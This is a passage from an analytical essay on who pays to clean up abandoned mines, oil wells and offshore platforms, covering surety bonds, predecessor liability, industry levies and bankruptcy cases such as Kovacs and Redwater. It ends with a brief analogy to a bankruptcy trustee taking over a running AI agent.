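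A surety is a separate company that guarantees a bond with its own money, but it can run out of money too. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes how well-capitalised insurers left West Virginia's market as coal declined, and the insurer Indemnity National took much of their place. Its premiums rose from $2.9 million in 2013 to $105 million in 2023, and it now guarantees about 70 percent of the state's coal-mine bonds, worth $620 million. Of the 472 mines it covered in 2022, only 49 produced more than a trivial amount of coal. About half of its total liability came from mines that had produced nothing since 2015.

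Sureties, like insurers, depend on their customers not all failing together. Suppose a surety guarantees 400 mines for $1.5 million each, and each mine has a 3 percent chance of defaulting in a given year. The surety can expect 12 defaults a year, costing $18 million. If the defaults are independent, more than 24 will occur in less than one year in a thousand, so $36 million would almost always be enough. But if one company owns 80 of the mines and fails, the surety owes $120 million at once. A fall in the price of coal could cost it even more.

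West Virginia faced such a failure in 2020, when ERP Environmental Fund, a large coal operator whose bonds came from the surety Indemnity National, laid off its workforce. The state could have claimed the bonds, but its mining regulator decided not to because it concluded that the claim would probably make the surety insolvent. The state never pursued Indemnity National for payment.

Suppose a surety with $100 million guarantees $600 million of bonds in one state, including $120 million for an operator that has just failed. If the regulator claims the $120 million, it receives at most $100 million, and the surety has no money left to back the other $480 million of bonds. If it claims nothing, the other operators can keep mining and perhaps restore some of their own land. Waiting may be the better choice for the regulator that year. But once mine owners and sureties expect the regulator to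 wait, a bond no longer gives them much reason to restore the land. In the formula, q falls to zero even though the surety still has money.

An operator can gain the same protection by accumulating enough liabilities of its own. Diversified Energy owned about 68,000 wells when Macey and colleagues collected their data, more than the next five producers combined. About 23,000 of these produced no gas between 2021 and 2023. Macey and colleagues estimate that plugging the company's wells would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, roughly three times its stock-market value of $1.14 billion. In 2021 Diversified agreed with Pennsylvania to plug 50 abandoned wells a year. At that rate, the company would need about 740 years to plug all its wells in the state.

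Macey and colleagues have better evidence about regulators' motives in West Virginia than in Pennsylvania. West Virginia's regulator concluded that a claim would endanger the surety. For Pennsylvania, they suggest fear of bankruptcy as one explanation for the lenient agreement. Regulators may also be short of staff or under political pressure, and some may believe that a large operator can maintain old wells cheaply. Whatever the regulators' reasons, Diversified has little incentive to close wells faster. Most states classify a well as idle only after 12 months without production, and many of Diversified's wells appear to produce just enough gas to avoid that classification.

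Macey and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to make companies pay is to require a bond for the full cost, backed by assets that a regulator can quickly turn into cash. *A Cautionary Tale Out of West Virginia*, an article in the Texas Law Review, also uses the ERP bankruptcy to argue for stronger federal requirements, in this case for metal mines. Full-cost bonds work best when a company must post them before it digs. If Pennsylvania suddenly demanded more than $1 billion from Diversified, the demand might cause the bankruptcy the state wants to avoid. For companies already in that position, Macey and colleagues suggest as a last resort that the government pay part of the clean-up in return for close supervision and an orderly shutdown.

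### The cost of a larger bond

Oil companies object that large bonds take money away from useful work. KODA and Greylock, Utah's two largest gas producers, supported the state's proposed bonding rules because they thought the rules would let companies invest in production or plug old wells instead of "unnecessarily locking up" capital (KODA and Greylock, 2026). The Western Energy Alliance, a trade group, argued in a letter to the BLM, *Request to Address Pending Increased Statewide Bonding Requirements* (2025), that raising statewide bonds from $25,000 to $500,000 would seriously harm small companies on federal land.

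Cash bonds are a real burden, especially for low-producing wells. If a company could earn 12 percent by investing in its business and a cash bond earns 4 percent, the bond costs it 8 percent a year, or $5,680 on a $71,000 bond. At $70 a barrel, a well that produces one barrel a day brings in about $25,600 a year, so the bond would cost 22 percent of its revenue, compared with 2.2 percent for a well that produces ten barrels a day.

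A full-cost bond would therefore close some of the weakest wells early. But if a well can't support $5,680 a year, its owner is unlikely to find $71,000 for the final clean-up, so the low bond mostly hides a cost that somebody else will have to pay. Texas's experience suggests that when weak companies leave, stronger ones take over much of the better production.

The objection is more convincing about the surety bond market. In comments on the 2024 rule, small operators told the BLM that sureties demand high premiums and a lot of collateral. As in California, these terms may shut out competent companies along with reckless ones. A regulator can reduce this problem by accepting several forms of bond and by returning part of the money whenever the company plugs a well. The refunds also address KODA and Greylock's point about plugging, because a company that closes wells gets its capital back.

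New Mexico's regulators voted in July 2026 to raise financial assurance for high-risk wells, according to *Oil industry frets over New Mexico plan to avoid abandoned wells* (Lee, 2026). The vote followed the hearings at which Arscott had argued against larger bonds. *New Mexico Demands Higher Oil Well Bonding* (Hedden, 2026) reports that the state's taxpayers had paid to plug about 1,000 wells in 20 years. Targeting risky wells spares healthy companies, but it requires money from the companies least able to provide it.

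A regulator could also let a company build up its bond while the well is productive. At 4 percent interest, yearly deposits of about $5,900 would reach $71,000 in ten years. The company never has to raise the whole sum at once, but the public is poorly protected at first. If the company failed after three years, the regulator would have about $18,500 and need another $52,500 to close the well.

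## Can earlier owners or the whole industry be made to pay?

In the last example, a company that failed three years into a ten-year savings plan left the regulator $52,500 short of the cost of closing its well. A government that doesn't want taxpayers to cover the gap can seek the money from the well's earlier owners, who may have made most of the profit from it, or from a levy on the rest of the industry.

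### Why selling a platform doesn't end the duty to remove it

Under predecessor liability, earlier owners of a site must pay to close it if the present owner cannot. The United States applies this rule to oil and gas in federal waters, where closing a site is a much bigger job than on land. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *National Environmental Policy Act Review of Apache Corporation's Structure Removal Application* describes the work for one platform in 161 feet of water off Louisiana. A crew cuts the steel piles at least 15 feet below the seabed, takes the deck ashore, sinks the frame at an artificial reef and trawls the area for debris.

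A company takes on the duty to decommission when it drills a well, installs a platform or buys into a lease that already has an unplugged well, according to the law firm King & Spalding's note *The Role of Joint Operating Agreements in Managing Boomerang Liabilities*. The duty lasts until somebody finishes the work. A buyer can promise the seller to pay, but the government can still pursue the seller if the buyer fails. The seller is not responsible for anything later owners add, as the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2026) explains in a proposed rule.

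Liability is "joint and several", so the government can order any one of the liable companies to do all the clean-up work. In 2020 the Interior Department proposed going through the earlier owners in turn, starting with the most recent. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (2023), which orders the work, dropped that plan, so it can go straight to the owner most able to pay.

Bullwinkle, a platform that Shell installed in the Gulf of Mexico in 1988, shows how long the chain of owners can become. In 2010 Shell sold it to Superior Energy, an oilfield services company, which passed a 49 percent share to Dynamic Offshore Resources. SandRidge Energy bought Dynamic in 2012 and sold its Gulf business to Fieldwood Energy two years later. When Fieldwood went bankrupt, a new company, QuarterNorth, took over its best platforms, including Bullwinkle, and Talos Energy then bought QuarterNorth,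 according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore regulation.

If all the later owners failed, Shell could still have to remove the platform and plug the wells it drilled. But if Dynamic had drilled two more wells in 2011, Shell would owe nothing for those, and the public would probably have to pay. NS Energy reports that Shell also agreed to pay the buyer, Superior, an undisclosed amount once decommissioning is complete, which gives Superior a reason to finish the job.

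Predecessor liability, which keeps a seller liable after the sale, can discourage companies from selling old wells only to shed liabilities, while still allowing useful sales. In an earlier example, a large company sold a well to a small one that had a 70 percent chance of failing before it paid the $50,000 plugging cost. The two companies gained $35,000 between them, all at the state's expense. If the seller stays liable, it has a 70 percent chance of having to pay the $50,000 itself, which costs it $35,000 on average and cancels the gain. A buyer that could earn an extra $20,000 from the well through lower running costs would still find the deal worthwhile. The rule doesn't require anyone to deposit money in advance, but it works only if the seller expects to still be in business when the bill arrives.

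### How Fieldwood's platforms came back to Apache

In 2013 the oil company Apache sold its shallow-water business in the Gulf, including a subsidiary called GOM Shelf, to Fieldwood. Fieldwood took on the duty to decommission everything it had bought. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2018, recovered, and filed again in August 2020.

In its second bankruptcy, Fieldwood proposed that QuarterNorth get its better properties. The old Apache properties would go into a separate company, which would use the income from their remaining oil and gas to pay for their decommissioning. That company was later merged into GOM Shelf. Shell, BP, ConocoPhillips and Marathon objected that the plan did not deal properly with Fieldwood's environmental duties, according to Offshore Engineer's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan*. These companies had sold properties to Fieldwood or Apache, or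 had contracts with Fieldwood, and could expect some of the bills. The court approved the plan in June 2021.

By April 2022 GOM Shelf had told regulators that it couldn't pay to decommission some of the properties. The government ordered Apache and other current and former owners to do the work. Apache's parent company describes the consequences in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its 2025 annual report. A trust account, which receives a share of the fields' profits, covers part of the cost. Apache also agreed to lend GOM Shelf up to $400 million for the work once that money runs out. At the end of 2025, Apache expected to recover only another $40 million from the remaining security, while it estimated its own potential bill at $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. (This includes some properties that it had sold to other companies.)

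The rule has worked well for taxpayers so far, because Apache, a solvent company, is paying for much of what Fieldwood left behind. But it didn't make Fieldwood more careful, because a judgment-proof company has the same incentives whether its unpaid costs fall on the public or on another company.

Earlier owners can also resist for years. Off California, the last owner of the platforms Hogan and Houchin gave up its lease in 2020, and the government turned to ConocoPhillips, Oxy and Devon to remove them. The three companies argue that under the rules in force in 1991, when they or their predecessors left the lease, the duty to remove a platform arose only when the lease ended. The government changed those rules in 1997. Bud's Offshore Energy reports that the case has lasted more than five years and has delayed the removal of both platforms. A company related to Devon was an owner for 45 of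 the 600 months in which the lease produced oil and gas, yet Devon could have to pay the full cost of removal under joint and several liability.

Former owners then sue one another over their shares. In a November 2025 case described in Mondaq's *To Determine a Predecessor Lessee's Liability for Decommissioning Costs*, a federal judge in Louisiana ruled that a former owner had to contribute because its old contract with its partners had not clearly released it. In an earlier case, a different contract had freed a former owner from contributing. These disputes don't affect what the government can demand, but they make it hard for a seller to know what it will owe.

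### Should a rich former owner take the place of a bond?

The government may not need a bond from the small company that now owns the platform, since it can pursue earlier owners such as Shell or Apache. The Interior Department has given two different answers within two years on whether it needs one.

In 2015 GAO found that bonds and similar guarantees covered less than 8 percent of an estimated $38.2 billion in offshore decommissioning costs, mainly because officials often waived the requirement. The Interior Department (2024) responded with a rule meant to protect taxpayers from these costs. Under the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024), a company has to provide extra financial assurance, even if a former owner is solvent, unless the company or a current co-owner has an investment-grade credit rating or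 the lease holds oil and gas worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning. The bureau expected the rule to require $6.9 billion in new assurance, of which small businesses would have had to provide about $6 billion, according to Offshore's *US Interior Department announces ‘rollback’ of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026).

In March 2026 the bureau proposed counting former owners. Its estimates use updated costs, so its figure for the 2024 rule is slightly higher than before.

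| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest credit rating that exempts a company | BBB− | BB− |
| Does a former owner with that rating exempt the present owner? | No | Yes, for the work the former owner is liable for |
| Chance that the cost estimate used to set the bond is high enough | 70% | 50% |
| Extra assurance required | $7.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Yearly cost to companies | $567 million | $59 million |

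Most of the reduction comes from counting former owners, which by itself would remove $5.8 billion of the assurance. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management says former owners would then "serve the same purpose as surety companies".

Smaller producers support the proposal. IPAA's *Coalition Offshore Financial Assurance Comment Letter* (2026), from a group that includes associations of independent oil companies, argues that existing law protected taxpayers from nearly all decommissioning costs and that companies had bought and sold leases on that understanding. Talos, Bullwinkle's latest owner, warned in 2023 that larger bonds would leave small companies with less money for production and decommissioning. The bureau adds that many sellers now protect themselves by demanding a bond or trust account from the buyer. A buyer might then have to guarantee the same work twice.

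Their case is stronger than it may look. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009, and the bureau reports that the recent rise in losses comes from properties with no earlier owner to pursue. The bureau could still demand bonds for those properties under the proposal.

The large companies oppose it. Chevron estimates that it could have to pay about $2 billion to meet the obligations of owners who default, according to Bud's Offshore Energy. The American Petroleum Institute's *API and LMOGA Comments on BOEM Proposed Rule* (2026), written with a Louisiana trade group, argues that the proposal would turn former owners into "involuntary sureties". Unlike a real surety, a company that sold a platform 20 years ago earns no fee for the risk and may be unable to obtain security now. It also has no control over how the present owner runs the platform. The institute also points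 out that being liable for the physical work if a buyer defaults is different from having to guarantee the buyer in advance.

This objection is convincing for old sales, because sellers could reasonably expect the government to collect bonds from the buyers. It is weaker for future sales, because a seller can choose a financially stronger buyer or insist on security before signing. The institute expects sellers to do this, which would cancel much of the promised saving. The institute also has an interest in the bonds, because if the present owner has lodged one, the government can use it before calling on the institute's members.

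The bureau describes counting former owners as a return to its previous practice, but the institute says the government has repeatedly rejected the idea.

Counting former owners costs the public little as long as those owners survive. The bureau relies on the low chance, about 0.87 percent, that a company with a BB− rating defaults in any one year. But a platform may not need decommissioning for decades. At a constant 0.87 percent a year, a company has a 16 percent chance of defaulting within 20 years, compared with about 4 percent at the BBB− rate of 0.21 percent. The public loses only if the present owner fails as well, but a long slump in oil prices could ruin both. The bureau reviews companies every year and could ask for a bond when a former owner's rating drops, but by then the present owner may be unable to get one, as Wyoming found with its coal companies.

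A bond from the present owner also gives that company a reason to do the work, which a former owner's wealth does not. The 2024 rule therefore seems the better protection, provided companies don't have to pay twice. The proposal sensibly avoids double payment by accepting a single bond that names both the government and the former owner. The institute supports this too, and the bureau could adopt it without excusing the present owner from posting a bond. Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* (2026) reports that environmental groups oppose the proposal because it shifts clean-up costs to taxpayers.

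Comments on the proposal closed on 15 May 2026, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, and no final rule seems to have followed, so the 2024 rule remains in the regulations. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Interior Department merged the bureau with its sister agency for offshore safety in July. When the bureau published its proposal, it had not yet demanded any of the extra money under the 2024 rule. States and industry groups had sued to block that rule. A judge refused to suspend it in March 2025, and a month later both sides agreed to pause the case.

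### Sharing the cost across an industry

Predecessor liability fails when every owner has gone. Some governments therefore charge the whole industry for a shared fund that pays for abandoned sites. A shared fund can pay in full with much less money than separate bonds would need. Suppose 100 mines will each cost $10 million to close, and each has a $2.5 million bond. The regulator holds $250 million, but if four mines fail, it can use only those four bonds, worth $10 million, towards a $40 million bill. A shared fund of $60 million could pay the whole bill and have $20 million left.

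Unlike a bond, a levy is never refunded, so an owner forfeits nothing by walking away, and its past payments give it no reason to finish the work. Careful companies also have to help pay for the work that careless ones abandon.

Alberta and Western Australia both charge companies according to how much clean-up they are responsible for, but they use the money differently.

| | Alberta's Orphan Well Association | Western Australia's Mining Rehabilitation Fund |
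|---|---|---|
| Levy | C$135 million in 2024/25, divided by share of liabilities | 1% of each company's liabilities a year, or about A$40 million in total |
| Savings | Small, because it spends most of the levy soon after collecting it | Roughly A$300 million by mid-2023 |
| Backlog | Several thousand wells to plug, and more sites to restore | More than 190,000 old shafts, pits and other mine features, mostly older than the fund |
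| Who chooses the work | The association, once the regulator has declared a site an orphan | The state's mining department |

In Alberta, the provincial energy regulator sets the total levy each year and bills companies for their shares. A company with 2 percent of the industry's estimated liabilities would have paid C$2.7 million in 2024/25. The Orphan Well Association, a non-profit with industry, regulator and government representatives on its board, then hires the cleanup crews.

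The Alberta system collects little in good years to prepare for bad ones. When oil prices fall, more companies fail and the survivors have less money to pay a higher levy. Since 2017, the provincial and federal governments have agreed to lend the association more than C$500 million, which it has to repay from future levies. The levy has more than doubled since 2019/20, when it was C$60 million.

When companies fail, the survivors' costs can rise quickly. If the failed companies held a share s of all liabilities, the survivors' clean-up costs grow by a fraction s / (1 − s). A failed share of 10 percent adds about 11 percent to their costs, and a share of 50 percent doubles them, which could push more companies into bankruptcy. Alberta's conventional oil and gas sites will cost more than C$30 billion to clean up, so the fund can work only if solvent companies deal with nearly all of them. If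 the association had to pay a tenth of that bill, a levy of C$135 million a year would take about 22 years to cover it.

Western Australia collects money from mining companies in advance. Since 2014 most of them have had to report the land they have disturbed, and the state uses a fixed rate per hectare for each type of land to assess their liability. The highest rate is A$50,000, for land such as the riskier tailings ponds. A company with 100 hectares of such ponds has an assessed liability of A$5 million and pays 1% of that, A$50,000, each year. Companies with liabilities of A$50,000 or less pay nothing, and many of the largest mines are outside the scheme because they operate under separate agreements with the state.

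The levy replaced most of the state's mining bonds, which were worth more than A$1 billion. This freed a lot of capital for mining companies, but the fund started almost empty. The company that owned the Ellendale diamond mine collapsed in 2015, about a year after the levy became compulsory, and could have paid the fund no more than a few percent of its assessed liability by then. The state can still demand a bond from a mine it considers especially risky.

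Because the state charges for disturbed land, companies save a little by restoring it early. In the example, restoring half of the ponds would save the company about A$25,000 a year, which is a weak incentive if the work costs A$2.5 million. The 1 percent rate also doesn't depend on how likely a company is to fail. An insurer would charge a company with a 5 percent yearly chance of failure about 5 percent of its clean-up cost, and one with a 0.2 percent chance about 0.2 percent. The weaker company therefore pays a fifth of what its risk would justify, while the stronger one pays five times what its risk would justify.

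The fund can spend the levies only on sites that came under the scheme, and it spends the interest on older abandoned mines. If A$300 million earns 4 percent a year, that provides A$12 million, or about A$63 for each old mine feature. The state can make the most dangerous ones safe with this money, but it cannot clear the backlog. Any levy on AI agents would require the same choice between paying for past failures and saving for future ones.

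### Hazards that somebody has to manage at once

An orphan well can often be left for years before a crew deals with it, but other sites become dangerous within days if nobody looks after them. In those cases, a government may have to step in before deciding who will pay.

The Australian government had to take responsibility for the *Northern Endeavour*, an oil production vessel moored in the Timor Sea, after its owner collapsed. Woodside, a large Australian oil company, had sold the vessel in 2016 to Northern Oil and Gas Australia, a small company with no other significant business. In 2019 the offshore safety regulator halted production because of corrosion. Without that income, the company went into liquidation in February 2020. The vessel was still connected to its wells, and the federal government paid a contractor to keep a crew aboard and the equipment safe. The government later decided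 to disconnect the vessel, plug the wells permanently and clear the equipment from the seabed.

Parliament then passed a law to recover the money from the industry through a temporary levy. Since July 2021, offshore oil and gas producers have owed 48 Australian cents for every barrel of oil, or the equivalent amount of gas, until the government recovers its costs. A company that produces 50 million barrels a year pays A$24 million. The levy is easy to calculate, and the companies that produce the most pay the most. But it gives companies no reason to clean up sooner, because one that has cleaned up its sites pays the same per barrel as one that has neglected them.

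Many producers resented paying for a deal between two other companies. Woodside, which sold the vessel, also pays the levy, but its share is based on its production, not on the sale. Australia has since strengthened its own form of predecessor liability, which lets the government hold former owners responsible. It covers only companies that gave up their interests from 2021 onwards, so it came too late for the *Northern Endeavour*. The industry is in effect paying the levy because Australia had no such rule in 2016.

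A levy on producers was possible because Australia still had a large offshore industry. Germany's last hard-coal mine closed in December 2018, but the work that mining left behind has no end date. Mining has lowered parts of the Ruhr by more than 20 metres, so pumps have to keep rivers and rainwater from flooding towns. Other pumps have to keep salty mine water away from drinking water.

Since 2019 a foundation called RAG-Stiftung has paid for this permanent work. The government and the coal industry set it up in 2007, more than a decade before the last mine closed. The foundation received the industry's profitable businesses, above all the chemicals company that became Evonik, and has gradually sold shares to invest elsewhere. It initially expected to spend about €220 million a year.

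If costs rise at a rate g and investments earn r, a permanent fund needs

annual cost / (r − g)

With inflation at 2 percent, paying €220 million a year indefinitely, adjusted for inflation, requires €11 billion if returns are 4 percent and €22 billion if they are 3 percent. The foundation's assets have been worth between these two figures in recent years, but much of their value still depends on one chemicals company. The federal government and the two former coal-mining states have agreed to pay if the money runs out.

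The foundation is a good model for funding work that never ends, because it secured the money while the industry still owned something valuable. It would be hard to copy. Taxpayers had already subsidized German coal heavily for decades, and few declining industries own a large chemicals business they can hand over.

### Is plugging every orphan well worth the money?

A fund that can't pay for everything at once has to decide which sites come first. The best recent evidence comes from a federal programme in the United States that has given states billions of dollars since 2021 to clean up orphan wells. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a working paper from Resources for the Future, examined about 2,150 sites in six states. Cleaning them up cost roughly $145 million, or $67,000 a site on average. Five sites cost $1,000 each, and nine cost more than $1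 million each.

The paper estimates that cutting methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and raising nearby property values produced benefits of roughly $30 million to $170 million, or $14,000 to $79,000 a site, depending on the assumptions. The top of that range exceeds the cost, so the programme might have paid for itself, although the paper concludes that cleaning up most of the wells cost more than it was worth. Inspectors had measured methane at only a small number of wells, and at 75 to 80 percent of those, decommissioning cost more than the methane reduction was worth.

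The paper warns that its data are very limited and that its results depend heavily on the methods used. It also doesn't value groundwater protection separately, although house prices may reflect some of that benefit. Groundwater accounted for most of the gain in Boomhower's rough estimate for Texas. If the same is true in these six states, plugging would look much more worthwhile, but Boomhower's estimate is too uncertain to settle whether it is.

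The finding about which wells to choose is more secure. The paper concludes that plugging the wells that do the most environmental harm would easily be worth the cost in most cases. Suppose a state has 100 orphan wells that cost $67,000 each to plug. Plugging ten of them would bring benefits of $300,000 each, and plugging the others $20,000 each. Plugging all 100 would cost $6.7 million for $4.8 million of benefits, while plugging only the worst ten would cost $670,000 for $3 million. The state would have to inspect every well to find those ten, but even at $2,000 an inspection, that would add only $200,000.

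## Do clean-up duties survive bankruptcy?

A state or an industry fund pays less if some of a bankrupt owner's remaining money goes towards closing its wells. But the owner usually also owes banks, suppliers, staff and the tax authority, and can't pay them all. How much is left for closing the wells depends largely on whether the law treats that work as one more debt or as a duty that comes first.

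### What a bankruptcy trustee does

When an American company files for liquidation, nearly everything it owns goes into an estate run by a trustee, who finds the assets, sells them and shares out the proceeds. A creditor with a claim on a particular asset, such as a bank with a mortgage on a building, is paid first from the sale of that asset, up to the amount of the loan. The remaining money pays the costs of the bankruptcy, including the trustee's fee, and then certain favoured debts, such as recent wages and many taxes. These generally include up to $3,800 for each customer who paid in advance for household goods that never arrived. Suppliers and most other creditors then share whatever remains in proportion to their claims. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

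Some assets are not worth selling. Suppose a storage yard would fetch $200,000 once clean, but cleaning it would cost $500,000. Section 554 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is a burden to the estate or worth very little to it. Abandoning the yard normally returns it to the company and saves the other creditors $300,000. Since the company no longer has any money or staff, the state and the neighbours have to deal with the yard.

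### When a clean-up order becomes a debt

William Kovacs was the chief executive of Chem-Dyne, which ran a hazardous-waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. The state sued over polluted water and dead fish. In 1979 Kovacs settled, agreeing to an order to remove waste, stop polluting and pay $75,000. When he and the other defendants did not comply, a court appointed a receiver at Ohio's request, an outside manager who took over the site and Kovacs's assets to clean up. Kovacs filed for personal bankruptcy before the receiver had finished.

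In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that bankruptcy could cancel Kovacs's clean-up order, as it does most debts. Ohio had argued that the clean-up was a legal duty and not a debt. But Kovacs no longer controlled the site and could not have cleaned it himself, so the receiver wanted only money from him, and the Court concluded that the order had become a debt.

Ohio lost largely because of how it had enforced the order. The Court did not decide what would have happened if Kovacs had gone bankrupt before the state appointed a receiver. It also did not cancel the part of the order that banned further pollution, and it stressed that whoever holds a site must obey environmental law. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that states could pass laws giving clean-up judgments a claim on the polluter's property, which would put the state ahead of creditors without such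 a claim. She also thought the ruling could help a state when the polluter is a company, because a liquidated company has no future earnings and the state's best hope may be a share of its existing assets.

In 2009 a federal appeals court reached the opposite result for Apex Oil, which faced a clean-up bill of at least $150 million. According to *Apex Oil*, a note by the law firm Bracewell, the court ruled that the order survived the company's reorganisation because it required a clean-up and was not a substitute for payment. Christopher Palmese explains in an article for the American Bankruptcy Institute that Ohio had been entitled to money from Kovacs, but the government had no such right against Apex. A different appeals court had already ruled the other way, so the outcome may depend on where a company files.

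### A trustee who sent the guards home

Quanta Resources processed waste oil at sites in New York and New Jersey, and had accepted about 470,000 gallons of oil containing PCBs, industrial chemicals that can cause cancer. After Quanta went bankrupt in 1981, its trustee could not sell the New York site, which was mortgaged for more than it was worth, so he abandoned it. He removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, although toxic oil was leaking from its containers. New York then spent about $2.5 million making the site safe, according to the judgment in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), which FindLaw reproduces.

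The bankruptcy court had approved the abandonment because it considered the city and state better able than the trustee or the creditors to protect the public. Even if they were, the estate could at least have paid for a fence. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards".

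A footnote limits the rule to "imminent and identifiable harm", excluding violations that might happen later. The Court also left open whether New York could recover its $2.5 million ahead of other creditors. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, pointed out that section 554 contains no exception for hazards and complained that the majority had left the limits of its new exception unclear. Lower courts have since disagreed about how dangerous a site must be for the rule to apply.

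### Redwater's wells come before its bank

Canada has gone further. Redwater, a small Alberta oil and gas company, owed ATB Financial about C$5.1 million when it failed in 2015. Most of its 127 wells, pipelines and facilities were spent. Its receiver, Grant Thornton, kept the 17 most productive wells and some related equipment, and renounced everything else because closing the spent wells would probably cost more than the good ones would sell for. The Alberta Energy Regulator ordered the renounced sites closed and refused to allow the transfer of the good wells unless somebody dealt with the rest.

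The Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to two for the regulator in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), usually called *Redwater*. The law protected Grant Thornton from having to pay with its own money, but it did not release Redwater's estate from its clean-up duties. The majority reasoned that a regulator enforcing a duty to the public is not a creditor, so its demands are not ranked among the creditors' claims. The proceeds from selling Redwater's assets therefore had to go towards closing wells before the bank received anything.

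ATB knew about the closure duties when it made the loan, so the result is less harsh on the bank than it may seem. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that these duties had always been part of what the wells were worth, as if Redwater had paid the costs at the start. In a dissent, included with the full judgment in R.M. of Eye Hill's *Book of Authorities of the Applicants*, Justice Suzanne Côté argued that nobody would buy Redwater's good and bad wells together, because the package was worth less than nothing. If the receiver could not sell the good wells separately, they might end up as orphans too.

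*Kovacs* and *Redwater* differ less than their outcomes suggest. Both governments wanted a clean site, and both polluters could provide only money. Ohio's receiver asked for the money, while Alberta's regulator ordered the work. The majority in *Redwater* also found it too uncertain that the regulator would do the work itself and seek reimbursement. In practice, Alberta's Orphan Well Association does much of this work, and it cannot recover its costs beyond any deposit the company has paid. A regulator can therefore improve its position by ordering work instead of demanding payment.

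Redwater's only substantial assets were oil and gas properties that needed clean-up, so it was unclear whether the ruling covered other assets. The failure of Manitok Energy in 2018, with 907 wells, tested this. Its receiver sold some properties and held back about C$582,000 for two contractors with claims on those properties. One had supplied fuel, and the other had cleaned up well sites. The trial judge put the contractors ahead of closure work because the properties sold were unrelated to the ones awaiting closure, according to the ruling in Alvarez & Marsal's *Book of Authorities of the Applicant* (2021). An appeal court overturned that decision in 2022, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Alberta Court of Appeal Declines to Find Manitok is Distinguishable from Redwater* explains. An oil company's assets now form a single pool for closure work, according to Mondaq's *Priority of lien claims in a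 post-Redwater world*.

So the claim of the firm that had cleaned up some of Manitok's sites ranked behind the cost of cleaning up others. Contractors who know this will probably want payment in advance from a struggling oil company, which could delay the clean-up that the rule is meant to fund.

### One estate under four rules

Suppose a bankrupt oil company has a few good wells that sell for $5 million. It owes $4 million to a bank with a claim on those wells and $3 million to suppliers. Closing its spent wells will cost $2 million. The table leaves out the trustee's fee.

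| Rule | Clean-up gets | Bank gets | Suppliers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee can abandon the spent wells freely | $0 | $4 million | $1 million |
| Clean-up is an ordinary debt (*Kovacs*) | $0.4 million | $4 million | $0.6 million |
| Trustee must deal with hazards (*Midlantic*) | $1 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Closure comes first (*Redwater*) | $2 million | $3 million | $0 |

In the second row, the state and the suppliers share the $1 million left after the bank is paid, and each gets 20 cents on the dollar. The third row assumes that every spent well is an immediate hazard and that the court treats closure as a cost of the bankruptcy, although *Midlantic* did not settle whether it should. Even then, the money normally comes from what is left after the bank takes its share, and only the Canadian rule makes the bank pay.

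But giving the clean-up priority doesn't add money to the estate. If the good wells sold for $1 million, all of it would go towards the $2 million job under *Redwater*, and the state would still be $1 million short. If the wells were worthless, the clean-up would get nothing under any of the four rules. Manitok's unsold sites needed about C$44.5 million of closure work, far more than its receiver could raise. A bond is much better protection in such cases because the money comes from outside the estate. Redwater had never lodged a deposit, because the regulator demanded one only when a company's estimated liabilities exceeded its estimated assets, and Redwater did not fail that test until it was already in receivership.

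Giving clean-up duties a strong priority can also discourage anyone from managing the bankruptcy. If closing the wells would use up the whole estate, the bank has no reason to pay for a receiver. After *Redwater*, the lawyer Tom Cumming questioned whether insolvency proceedings would have any point when regulatory duties exceed the value of the estate. Unless the regulator or the industry pays for a receiver, even the good wells may go unsold.

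### How lenders and regulators responded

A bank that is repaid only after clean-up is paid for has a reason to check clean-up costs before lending. Within days of the ruling, the credit-rating agency Moody's predicted that Canadian banks would recover less from failed oil companies and might lend less to them, Investment Executive reported. Three months later, a Calgary energy company went bankrupt and planned to walk away from thousands of gas wells. Brad Herald of the Canadian Association of Petroleum Producers said lenders were now examining clean-up costs more closely, according to CFJC Today's *Bankruptcy of energy company may show lenders view industry differently* (2019). One bankruptcy is weak evidence that the ruling changed lending, especially since gas producers had other problems at the time.

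After the *Apex Oil* ruling in the United States, share and bond prices fell at financially stressed companies with the kind of clean-up duty that now survived reorganisation, and those companies had to pay more to borrow. They also did more to prevent pollution and released less of the pollutants concerned, as Shavell's theory predicts when a company can no longer leave so much of the cost to others. But higher borrowing costs can also push a weak company into bankruptcy.

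In 2016, after losing the Canadian case at trial, Alberta's regulator began requiring companies that bought wells to have assets worth at least twice their liabilities, instead of equal to them. The regulator won the case in 2019, but Alberta's enforcement of closure duties remains minimal, according to conference research summarised in *The Mess We're In* (Schaaf, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Giving those duties priority in bankruptcy does little to shrink the backlog of unclosed wells if companies can leave wells idle for decades before going bankrupt.

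At the same conference, the law professor Anna Lund warned about reverse vesting orders, which let a buyer take a company's valuable assets while a separate shell keeps the unwanted debts. Fieldwood's plan, which put its old platforms in a separate company, had a similar effect. Lund said Canadian courts had not yet used these orders to remove environmental duties but could.

### What could a trustee do with a running AI agent?

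These rulings concern oil, gas and toxic waste. Applying them to AI agents is an analogy from existing law, and a court might disagree.

Suppose the furniture shop files for liquidation in the United States. Its estate would include the bank balance, its rights in the agent's program, the customer records, any cryptocurrency wallet, and any rights under its contracts with the host and the model provider. The trustee needs the shop's credentials to control these assets and should collect them before the people who know them leave.

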